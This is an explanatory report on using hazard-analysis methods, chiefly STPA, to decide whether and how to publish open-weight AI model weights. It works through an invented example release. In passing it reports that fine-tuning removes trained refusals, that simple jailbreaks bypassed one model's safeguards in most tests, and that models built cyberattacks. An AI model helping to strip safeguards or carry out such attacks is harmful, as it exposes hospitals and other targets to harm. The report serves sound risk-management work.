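# Hazard Analysis for Deciding Whether and How to Release Open-Weight AI Models

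## What is decided when model weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The strongest ones now come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and are some months behind the best models whose weights are unpublished. A developer who publishes weights gives up most means of controlling how people use the model and cannot undo the release. Hazard analysis is a family of engineering methods for working out, before a system goes into service, how it could cause harm and what must be true to prevent that. A developer can use it to decide whether and when to publish a model, who should get it first, and on what terms.

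### What the weights are and what a copy allows

To run a language model, a program converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers the program multiplies by. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions get better. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, describes them as the billions of values that effectively make up the model. This is roughly right because the program around them is short and usually public. "Parameters" is a slightly wider term that includes a few other learned numbers, but in practice people use the two words interchangeably.

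At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model of 100 billion parameters fills about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running it typically takes several data-centre chips, owned or rented. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that this cost concentrates the misuse risk of the largest models among well-resourced actors. Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI. For any given level of ability, the cost barrier does not last long. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

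Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, and can pass the copy on. They can also change the model, for example by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples so that the weights shift towards some new behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own terminology, or a university on a language that commercial developers neglect.

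The same procedure can undo a model's safeguards, the measures meant to prevent harmful use. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, chiefly by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, or staff who watch for abuse, and these stay with the developer when the weights are released. A reuser (anyone who runs, modifies, hosts or builds on released weights) can remove the trained refusals through further training, even by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A reuser's altered copy can then spread to many other people.

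### The controls that end at publication

Suppose someone starts using a model to break into company networks. If the developer hosts the model, every request passes through the developer's computers. Its staff may notice the misuse in the logs, block the requests and close the account. They can also retrain the model and replace the old version for every user at once or, as a last resort, switch it off.

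When the weights are public, people can run the model on machines the developer doesn't know about. The developer has no logs to read and no accounts to close, and a filter works only if the reuser installs it. Reusers can also ignore a corrected version. Taking down the download page stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes these controls as permanently lost on release. Many reusers want this permanence because it gives them a model that no provider can alter or withdraw.

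Hosting does not guarantee control either, since attackers can do a lot through queries alone and safeguards vary in quality. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded versions of Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution. AISI, which has no such stake, reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot AI's model, also open-weight, refused none of the institute's hacking tasks.

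Publishing model weights cannot be undone, so a developer that hosts a model first keeps the option to publish later. This is an argument for caution, but a limited one. Delay deprives people who would have put the weights to good use, and it preserves the choice only while the developer keeps the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

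### Release as a choice among channels

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposes replacing the division between "open" and "closed" with six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open with data and code included. Gating, in which the developer chooses who gets access, is a separate decision that can apply to a hosted service or a download. Staged release fits a little awkwardly in the list because it is a way of moving between levels. The developer opens access to successively larger groups and decides again before each step. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes, smallest first, over nine months while it and outside partners studied possible harms.

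For the purpose of control, the main release channels differ as follows.

| Release channel | Who can run the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service for vetted users | People and organisations the developer has approved | Monitor, filter, ban, update and switch off, knowing who each user is |
| Hosted service for the public | Anyone with an account | The same, with less knowledge of who the users are |
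| Gated download | Approved applicants, and anyone to whom they pass the file | Turn applicants away and set licence terms |
| Public weights | Anyone with the hardware | Publish advice and newer versions, or stop offering the download |

The big drop is between the second and third rows. A gated download slows the spread of the weights, but Solaiman judged it unreliable as a technical mechanism because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot see them do it.

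Developers have recently used several channels to release a single model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without human help, only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In August Z.ai similarly began by giving selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-September the weights were public. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Each of these steps is a release action, a separate decision that changes who can obtain or run a model.

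### Loss, hazard, risk and safety constraint

A loss is an outcome that the people affected find unacceptable. For a family with a two-year-old and a garden pond, the loss is that the child drowns. The hazard is a state of the whole arrangement of pond, fence, gate, child and adults in which the child can get to the water with nobody watching. A hazard does not always lead to a loss. The gate can stand open all summer without harm, until one afternoon the child wanders out while an adult answers the telephone. Risk combines how likely the loss is with how bad it would be. A safety constraint is the condition that must hold to prevent the hazard. Here, the child must never be able to reach the water unwatched, which the family could enforce by installing a self-closing gate or filling in the pond.

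The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard more broadly, as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Under that definition, digging the pond would itself be a hazard. The narrower sense is more useful for a release decision because it identifies a condition that somebody can change.

A benchmark is a standardised test that compares models on a fixed set of tasks. It measures a model's capability, but the danger also depends on access, so a highly capable model that few people can use can be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can run. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to the August report by Axios. The score stayed the same when the weights, previously limited to a few security partners, were released to everyone. The release changed who could run the model, who could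 see how they used it, and who could stop them.

A hazard analysis uses such scores as one input. It also covers the people and institutions around the model, and it produces a set of conditions, each with someone responsible for maintaining it. One of several methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

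The decision has become more pressing because downloadable models have become more capable, especially at hacking. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best models from February. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 got about as far on these as a model from November 2025. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them than short tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also judged its cyber abilities to be level with those of a closed model from February, but judged its overall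 abilities to be level with those of one from December 2025.

Newer estimates do not show the gap narrowing further. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences. That lag is roughly four months measured to Kimi's first release in October, or five measured to the release of its weights.

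These figures are less certain than they look. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because private testers often run open models through outside hosts that may degrade them. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in what a model achieves. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that in a summer test on a 32-step simulated attack, the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models.

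Even so, a lag of roughly half a year is short for anyone who has to repair software. AISI calls it preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the safeguards. Epoch AI lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes, already published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks for only about $1,000 each. Closed models also keep improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest range in every completed run. If the lag holds, downloadable models with similar abilities would arrive in the first half of 2027.

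For a particular developer, how a model compares with the best closed models matters less than how it compares with what people can already download. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and tools. A model well below Kimi K3.1 Pro at hacking probably adds little marginal risk in that domain, while a more capable one would make new hacking abilities available to everyone at once. Marginal risk can mislead because every release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases can each seem to add little risk but together add a lot.

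The example release is an invented case with illustrative numbers. A developer has trained a 100-billion-parameter coding model and plans to publish its weights.

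## Choosing a hazard-analysis method

Each hazard-analysis method assumes that accidents happen in a certain way, and people who use it tend to find accidents of that kind. For example, engineers who expect accidents to begin with a broken part check the parts one by one. This search can miss the hazards of a weight release, because someone can use the model to steal from a hospital even if the file downloads correctly and the model runs as designed.

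These are the main candidates.

| Method | Question | Idea of how accidents happen | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | How could each part fail, and what would follow? | A part fails and the effects spread | Table of failures, ranked by a priority number |
| Fault tree | What combinations of events could cause this outcome? | Events combine in a chain | Tree of causes, with the smallest sufficient combinations |
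| Bow-tie | What stands between an event's causes and its consequences? | Barriers are missing or give way | One-page diagram of causes, consequences and controls |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | How could each step depart from what its designers intended? | A process deviates from its design | Table of deviations, causes and remedies |
| Quantitative risk modelling | How likely is the harm, and how large? | An attacker or accident passes through a series of uncertain steps | Estimate of expected harm, with a range |
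| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | How could those in control let a hazard arise? | Control is inadequate, even if every part works | Unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and safety requirements |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | How could ordinary variation in work add up to harm? | Small, normal variations reinforce each other | Map of linked activities and patterns of drift |

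### Failures, barriers and deviations

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the parts of a system and write down how each could fail, why, and with what effect. They score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. In a weight release, the parts would include the upload script, the licence page and the model's trained refusals. Analysts using FMEA should catch the risk of uploading the wrong version of the weights, which nobody can reverse. They would probably miss the harm a criminal could do with a model that works correctly, because the method starts from failures.

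Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Analysts start from a single outcome and work back through its causes, joining them with AND where all must occur and with OR where any one is enough. If the events are independent, the probability that all the events joined by AND occur is the product of their probabilities. Suppose an attacker who wants to use a hosted model against a company must get an account, get past the filters, obtain a working attack and find the flaw still unrepaired. With invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for these steps, the chance of success is 0.012. Publishing the weights removes the first two steps, which raises the chance tenfold to 0.12.

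A fault tree shows clearly what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights, but its events are rarely independent, because attackers who fail by one route try another. It also covers only the outcomes that someone thought to put at the top.

A bow-tie diagram has a harmful event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with controls drawn across the connecting lines. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries and recommended bow-ties to AI companies because they are simple and focus on controls. A bow-tie for a weight release would have few developer controls on its right-hand side, because the developer can't ban users, enforce filters or impose updates after publication. A small team could see this in an afternoon but could still overlook how controls depend on each other. For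 example, a licence that forbids misuse can't be enforced if nobody can notice the misuse.

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. A team takes each step of a process, states what should happen, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "early" and "other than". For a gated download, "more" might lead the team to consider an approved university passing the file to people outside it. The method suits the release procedure up to publication, since the developer designed that procedure and knows what it is for. It suits later reuse less well, because reusers have their own purposes. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, similarly set HAZOP aside because it assumes clear design intent, whereas they had to allow for adversaries. HAZOP is also laborious. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot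 collaboration* warns that a variant for robots generates many deviations and relies heavily on expert judgement.

### Putting numbers on the harm

In quantitative risk modelling, analysts split a threat into steps, estimate a probability for each, and combine them into an expected harm. For marginal risk, they do this twice and subtract:

extra harm = (attempts × success rate × damage, with the release) − (attempts × success rate × damage, without it)

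As a hypothetical example, suppose criminals attempt 2,000 attacks a year, each success does $1 million of damage, and a new model would raise their success rate from 2% to 3%. Releasing the model would add 20 successes, or $20 million of damage, a year. If it also made attacks so cheap that attempts doubled, it would add 80 successes, or $80 million, so the assumption about how attackers respond changes the estimate fourfold.

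The method is therefore only as reliable as its data. Carlucci and colleagues point out that analysts of cyber misuse have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of records. For loss of control, where people can no longer reliably check, stop or reverse what an AI system does, analysts have no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophes to count. A developer releasing a coding model could usefully estimate how much hacking the release would add, but a number for an unprecedented harm would be mostly guesswork. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models estimate one important input, the safety gap, before they build the model. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed.

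### STPA in four steps, and FRAM

STPA grew out of an accident model that the engineer Nancy Leveson published in 2004. In this model, people, organisations and software keep a process safe by acting on it and checking the results, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. The analysis has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, which hazards could lead to them, and which safety constraint would prevent each hazard.
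2. Draw the control structure, a map of who can direct whom, by what actions, and what information comes back.
3. Go through each control action and ask when it would lead to a hazard. Someone might fail to take it, take it in the wrong circumstances, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why someone might take an unsafe action, or why a safe one might not work. Turn each into a requirement.

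Withdrawing a download is sensible, but it can come too late, after thousands of people have copied the file. Analysts using STPA should catch late decisions like this, along with missing information and unassigned duties. STPA doesn't measure how good a model is at hacking, so they also need capability tests.

FRAM, developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, is suited to analyzing harm that builds up through ordinary work. Analysts describe each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, then look for ways small variations could spread from one activity to the next. For example, a developer that has published ten models without trouble might allow a little less time to test each new one, while its reviewers rely a little more on earlier results. The eleventh model could then get a much weaker check even though nobody broke a rule. FRAM works best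 when analysts can observe how people actually do the work, which is difficult before a first release. It also assumes that people are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it is a poor guide to deliberate misuse.

### Harm without a failed part

Suppose a developer publishes a model whose refusals worked in every test. A small firm fine-tunes it on customer-service transcripts, as the licence allows, and accidentally weakens the refusals. The firm assumes the original safety training still holds and puts the model in an app for teenagers. The developer never hears about it. Months later, the app gives a distressed 15-year-old dangerous advice.

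It is hard to say which part failed. The model did what its altered weights made likely, the licence permitted the change, and the firm used a standard procedure. An FMEA could include this case if somebody had thought to list "refusals weaken after fine-tuning" as a failure, but the method focuses analysts on the developer's own components. In STPA, they would also have to diagram the firm, its beliefs about the model, and the information that passes between the firm and the developer. They would find that the firm held a false belief and that nothing was in place to correct it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur while every component in a control loop works properly.

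This is the main reason to prefer STPA for weight releases, where much depends on people who never speak to each other. A reasonable objection is that the developer controls very little after publication, so a method built around control may have little to analyze. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) argues that mapping where people lack control is valuable in itself. The map can also include hosting sites, cloud companies and regulators, who can still act when the developer no longer can. But Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out collaboration and social influence, which are a large part of how open-source communities work.

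### Where STPA is weak

STPA produces no probabilities, so someone deciding on a release may receive a list of 80 unsafe control actions with no indication of which matter most. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, replies that expert judgement may be the best available guide when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. This argument is reasonable for unprecedented harms, but less so for hacking, where analysts have data and should use them.

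Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which still rely on judgement but let others inspect it. They did not measure how much analysts disagree, so a reader of one STPA cannot tell how much a second team would have added.

Adversaries are a further difficulty because STPA began as a way to prevent accidents, in which nobody studies the safety plan to find a way around it. William Young and Leveson introduced a security variant, STPA-Sec, in 2013. Analysts follow much the same steps but also consider how somebody could cause an unsafe action on purpose, for example by feeding false information to the person in charge. They focus more on vulnerable states that the defender can change than on guessing who will attack.

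STPA-Sec is an improvement, but it describes the defences at one moment. Attackers can change their approach afterwards, and a developer that has published its weights cannot update the copies people have already downloaded. Analysts therefore need people to try to defeat the safeguards, and some idea of who is likely to attack. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes a way to classify potential attackers before an open-weight release.

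### How the methods compare in practice

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared FMEA, fault trees and STPA in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system). For each method, the group had two hours of training and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

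| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The three shares of requirements that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall" add up to 100%, so they only compare how much each method contributed to the total. Recall normally means the proportion of everything there was to find, but these shares don't measure how many hazards all the groups missed, and a method can raise its share by producing a longer list. STPA's lead over FMEA is smaller for types of requirement, at seven percentage points. The comparison uses nine group results from students with little experience of safety analysis, so it is modest evidence that beginners find more with STPA and take longer.

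Studies in other industries also generally favour STPA, but some found advantages in other methods. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* summarises two comparisons for autonomous ships, which concluded that STPA covered the most important hazards. It also describes a study of mobile robots that found STPA superior to bow-ties but still recommended using both, and a study of car brakes in which STPA, HAZOP, FMEA and FRAM each had advantages. In medicine, the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* notes that FMEA and STPA can identify different causes and remedies, which supports combining methods more than choosing one.

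### Hazard analyses of AI systems

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an STPA of an open-weight release. The closest work concerns hosted models, medical and artistic tools, and AI systems inside a company.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI analysed its code-writing model Codex. OpenAI used something close to a preliminary system hazard analysis, a simpler method in which analysts list hazards by source and rank them. It reversed the usual order by testing the model's abilities first, because engineers normally know roughly what a system can do before they analyse it, but with language models they do not. It then gave each hazard one of four severity levels and one of five likelihood levels, and used the combination to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

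Khlaaf and colleagues initially rated biased code as "unacceptable". With OpenAI's usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation and better training data, the rating improved to "undesirable", which left the decision to senior management. Usage policies and blocked outputs depend on hosting. If OpenAI had published the weights, it would have had to rate the hazard again without them, and the rating might have returned to "unacceptable".

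Ratings also go out of date. Khlaaf and colleagues judged it improbable that people would use Codex to build weapons systems, because the model could write only short, tightly specified pieces of code, a limit that today's coding models don't have.

Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA works for AI by applying it to a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author met with developers of the medical systems, and interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 about the image generators. The team drew nine control diagrams and found that STPA's steps needed only small changes. They had to broaden the definition of loss to include loss of privacy and creativity, and they often found no channel for feedback between the people who assembled a dataset and those who later trained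 a model on it. There is a similar lack of feedback between the developer of an open-weight model and the people who reuse it.

The case studies show that STPA can be used on quite different AI systems. They had no comparison group, so they don't show that STPA finds more hazards than another method would. The case studies also led to PHASE, a guideline for people without training in system safety. Four graduate students tried an early draft of it.

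Mylius applied STPA to a scenario in which an AI agent working inside a company might leak the company's secrets. Other researchers had sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for this scenario. Mylius listed 18 hazards, analysed four unsafe control actions in detail, and found human and organisational causes that the sketch had not made explicit, such as commercial pressure to delay a shutdown. This result is encouraging for STPA, but the sketch was not meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same things.

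On the effort required, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. The pilot's report concluded that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a judgement in hindsight, and one of the report's two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

Carlucci and colleagues come closest to comparing hazard-analysis methods on AI. They described a generic AI developer based on public documents, then applied STPA, FRAM and Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for finding gaps in a plan before the system is built, to the developer's internal use of coding agents. STECA revealed duties that published safety policies assign to nobody. STPA mainly revealed checks and interventions that come too late, while FRAM suggested how sound controls could gradually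 weaken through everyday use.

The lists overlapped little, though Carlucci and colleagues had chosen the methods to complement each other and the same team applied all three. They had no access to a real company's records, so the hazards they listed are candidates that a developer would need to check. Their results support using STPA and FRAM together, but the combination is untested for a weight release, where thousands of unknown people outside the company would reuse the model.

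### Using a language model as an analyst

STPA is slow partly because someone must consider every way each control action could go wrong. Language models are good at this sort of tedious listing. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of an app that recommends walking trails. The model suggested 1,159 hazards from 145 losses in a few minutes, for less than $2. Merging these under human supervision left 50, some of them useful and unexpected, such as the app sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. Somebody still had to decide which of the 50 deserved attention, and that step already took the most effort before models could help with the listing.

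*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that leaves less to the language model. Ordinary software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and way the action could go wrong. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The tool also checks for vague requirements and invented safety standards. In a test with 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, adding a set of written rules raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%.

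The choice of model still made a large difference. On three systems, including an infusion pump and a car's emergency brakes, the average number of unsafe control actions listed ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar counts, so a developer that used only one model could mistake a consistent answer for a complete one. A longer list is not necessarily better, since it may contain more repetition. For now it seems sensible to have two or more models draft separate lists, then have people who know the release check them and add what is missing.

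### A rule for choosing and combining

Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to use several techniques. They are also cooler about STPA than its advocates, and "encourage" it where they "recommend" bow-ties. For a weight release, a practical rule is to choose by the type of harm, and then fit the work to the time and data available:

- If the harm would come from a slip in the release procedure, such as publishing the wrong file, use FMEA or HAZOP.
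- If it would come from a familiar kind of attack, lay out the steps in a fault tree. Add a quantitative estimate if there are data for the main steps, and report a range.
- If it depends on what several organisations do, know or fail to tell each other, use STPA. Add STPA-Sec and adversarial testing if anyone might cause the harm deliberately.
- If the developer has released several models and kept records of how it did so, use FRAM to look for standards that have slipped.

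Most serious releases will involve more than one of these methods. STPA is a sensible starting point because its loss scenarios help analysts decide which probabilities are worth estimating. With only a day or two, a team can draw a bow-tie for the worst loss and cross out every control that stops working once the weights are published. With a few weeks, it can carry out an STPA for that loss alone, although Mylius notes that this still requires a detailed control structure. If a severe loss remains possible and the team lacks the time or data to analyse it, a hosted trial can provide some of both while the developer can still switch the model off.

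For the invented example release, this means an STPA of the whole decision, with a separate numerical estimate for hacking.

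## Listing losses and hazards and mapping who can control what

The fictional developer in the example release starts its STPA by listing the outcomes it wants to prevent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lets analysts include any outcome that any stakeholder finds unacceptable. In a weight release, the stakeholders include hospitals that criminals might use the model to attack and hospitals that would have used it to find vulnerabilities in their own networks.

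### Losses from publishing and from withholding

The team settles on five losses:

- **L1:** People die or suffer serious injury.
- **L2:** People lose money, private data or essential services to cyberattacks.
- **L3:** Researchers and outside reviewers cannot study the model or check the developer's claims about it.
- **L4:** People go without useful AI because hosted services do not suit them.
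- **L5:** A few companies or governments decide who can use advanced AI.

Publishing the weights could cause L1 and L2, while withholding them could cause the other three losses, which correspond to benefits of openness that Tse and colleagues describe. For example, some research into how a model works internally requires the weights, and a clinic may be unable to send patient records to an outside service. According to the online journal Just Security, most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build an advanced model, so they adapt open ones to local languages and laws. Withholding could also cause L2 if it leaves defenders without a tool as good as the attackers'.

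Next, the team lists the hazards, links each to its losses, and inverts each into a constraint.

| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **H1:** People who intend serious harm can run the model without working safeguards before likely targets are ready | L1, L2 | People who intend serious harm must not be able to run the model without working safeguards until likely targets are ready |
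| **H2:** Reusers rely on safeguards that no longer work | L1, L2 | Reusers must know which safeguards work in the copy they run |
| **H3:** Copies with a known serious flaw stay in use | L1, L2 | Anyone running a copy with a known serious flaw must correct it or stop using it |
| **H4:** Attackers have a capable model before defenders can run a comparable one on their own systems | L2 | Defenders must be able to run a comparable model at least as early as attackers |
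| **H5:** People outside the developer cannot inspect, adapt or privately run the model | L3, L4, L5 | People outside the developer must be able to inspect, adapt and privately run the model |

The hazards on the list are conditions that would make downloading the weights dangerous, such as hospitals that have not yet patched their software. The list leaves out "anyone can download the weights" because a developer that plans to publish a model has to let people download it. Leveson and Thomas likewise exclude "aircraft in flight" from the hazards of aviation because planes have to fly.

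Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to assume the worst conditions outside the system. Designers of a nuclear plant assume the wind will blow towards the town, and this team likewise assumes that some capable criminal will want the model, so it can't dismiss H1 on the grounds that most people are honest.

Whether and how the team releases the model depends largely on which losses it lists. If it had listed only L1, it could have satisfied every constraint by never publishing, and if it had listed only L3, L4 and L5, it would have published at once. With all five, the constraints for H1 and H5 conflict, and the team has to look for a release that comes close to meeting both. It might give defenders a gated download first and publish after they have made repairs, although an approved defender could leak the file. STPA has no method for weighing a death against a concentration of power, so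 the board has to make that judgement. It should do so before it sees the test results, when it is less tempted to pick weights that justify what it already wanted to do.

### Whether caution costs too much

Developers tend to study the harms of publishing a model more closely than the harms of withholding it. AI Frontiers' commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that the harms of withholding deserve more weight. If companies publish only models that trail their best, everyone else must rent the best ones from a few firms and can't inspect or change them. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 adapted versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, which shows that people want to change the models they use. The commentary concludes that open release should be the default and that governments should restrict it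 only when there is strong evidence of a risk they can't reduce more cheaply.

It also judged that the best models gave criminals a negligible advantage. That claim is hard to defend now that GLM-5.3 has built attacks from Firefox's security fixes.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue, by contrast, that the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about more capable models, and that by the time clear evidence of harm arrives, nobody can take the weights back. But waiting can also do permanent harm. For example, if a clinic suffers a breach while the developer waits, its patients can't regain their privacy.

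The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that governments could require outside testing and a written release decision. It disagrees with Özcan and colleagues mainly about who has the burden of proof. The commentary wants anyone who restricts a model to show that the risk is unacceptable, whereas Özcan and colleagues want the developer to show that the model is safe enough to open.

If the example model is no better at security work than the open-weight models people can already download, defenders lose little when the developer withholds it. If it is much better, defenders lose more, but publishing it also adds more risk.

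### The control structure

In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a map in which each controller directs the people or things below it. In this map, adapters are reusers who modify the model, and deployers are reusers who offer it to others in a product.

| Link | Control action | Feedback | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators and regulators → developer | Set duties, investigate, fine | Safety plans, incident reports | Continues, but can't recall copies |
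| Board → safety and release teams | Approve, delay or refuse release | Risk reports | **Ends** for this model |
| Safety team → release team | Clear the model or demand more tests | Test results, release plans | **Ends** for this model |
| Developer → users of its hosted service | Filter, ban, update, switch off | Usage logs | **Ends** for anyone running a copy |
| Release team → hosting platform | Upload, gate or withdraw the download | Download counts, abuse reports | Weakens, since existing copies remain |
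| Developer → adapters and deployers | Set licence terms, publish advice and new versions | Whatever they choose to report | Weak, since they can ignore it |
| Hosting platform → adapters | Remove uploads, close accounts | Uploads, complaints | Begins, on that platform only |
| Adapters → their copies | Fine-tune, add or remove safeguards | Their own tests, if any | Begins |
| Deployers → users | Filter, check ages, close accounts | Usage logs, complaints | Begins, if the deployer bothers |
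| People affected → any of the above | Complain, sue | Often none | Weakens, since the source is hard to trace |

Leveson and Thomas are explicit that an arrow in a control structure represents only a means of giving an instruction, and they leave the question of whether people follow it to later steps. A licence, for example, lets a developer prohibit certain uses, but users may not comply. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

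Drawing the map already reveals some problems. If a researcher tells the developer about a serious flaw, the developer gets feedback but lacks control, because it can't install the fix on anyone else's machine. The people affected are in a worse position. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent message can't tell which model wrote it or who modified that model. Tse and colleagues note that reusers can remove the labels meant to identify AI-generated content, which makes tracing even harder.

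### When nobody is in control

If someone downloads the model to a private computer, removes its refusals and uses it alone, only that user can control how it is used, and the user may also be the source of the danger. In STPA, the analyst looks for a controller to hold responsible for each constraint, and in this case there is no suitable one.

One constraint from Carlucci and colleagues requires safeguards to match or exceed the abilities of a deployed model "at all times". A company that hosts its model can keep working to meet this constraint. If it publishes the weights instead, it can meet the constraint on the day of release but has no way to maintain it after somebody fine-tunes a copy.

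One response is to act before release. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw the system's boundary around the things its designers can influence. The weights are inside that boundary until publication. Afterwards, private copies are outside it, like the wind around the nuclear plant, so the developer has to prepare for them before publication. For H1, the developer could keep dangerous material out of the training data, delay publication until likely targets have made repairs, or decide not to publish. For H3, it could search for serious flaws during a hosted trial, while an update still reaches every user.

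The other response is to assign the constraint to someone who still has control. The AI Frontiers commentary lists several candidates: banks can block payments, security companies can repair software, and laboratories that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests. A bank can stop a transfer without knowing that a model planned the theft. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly suggests that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

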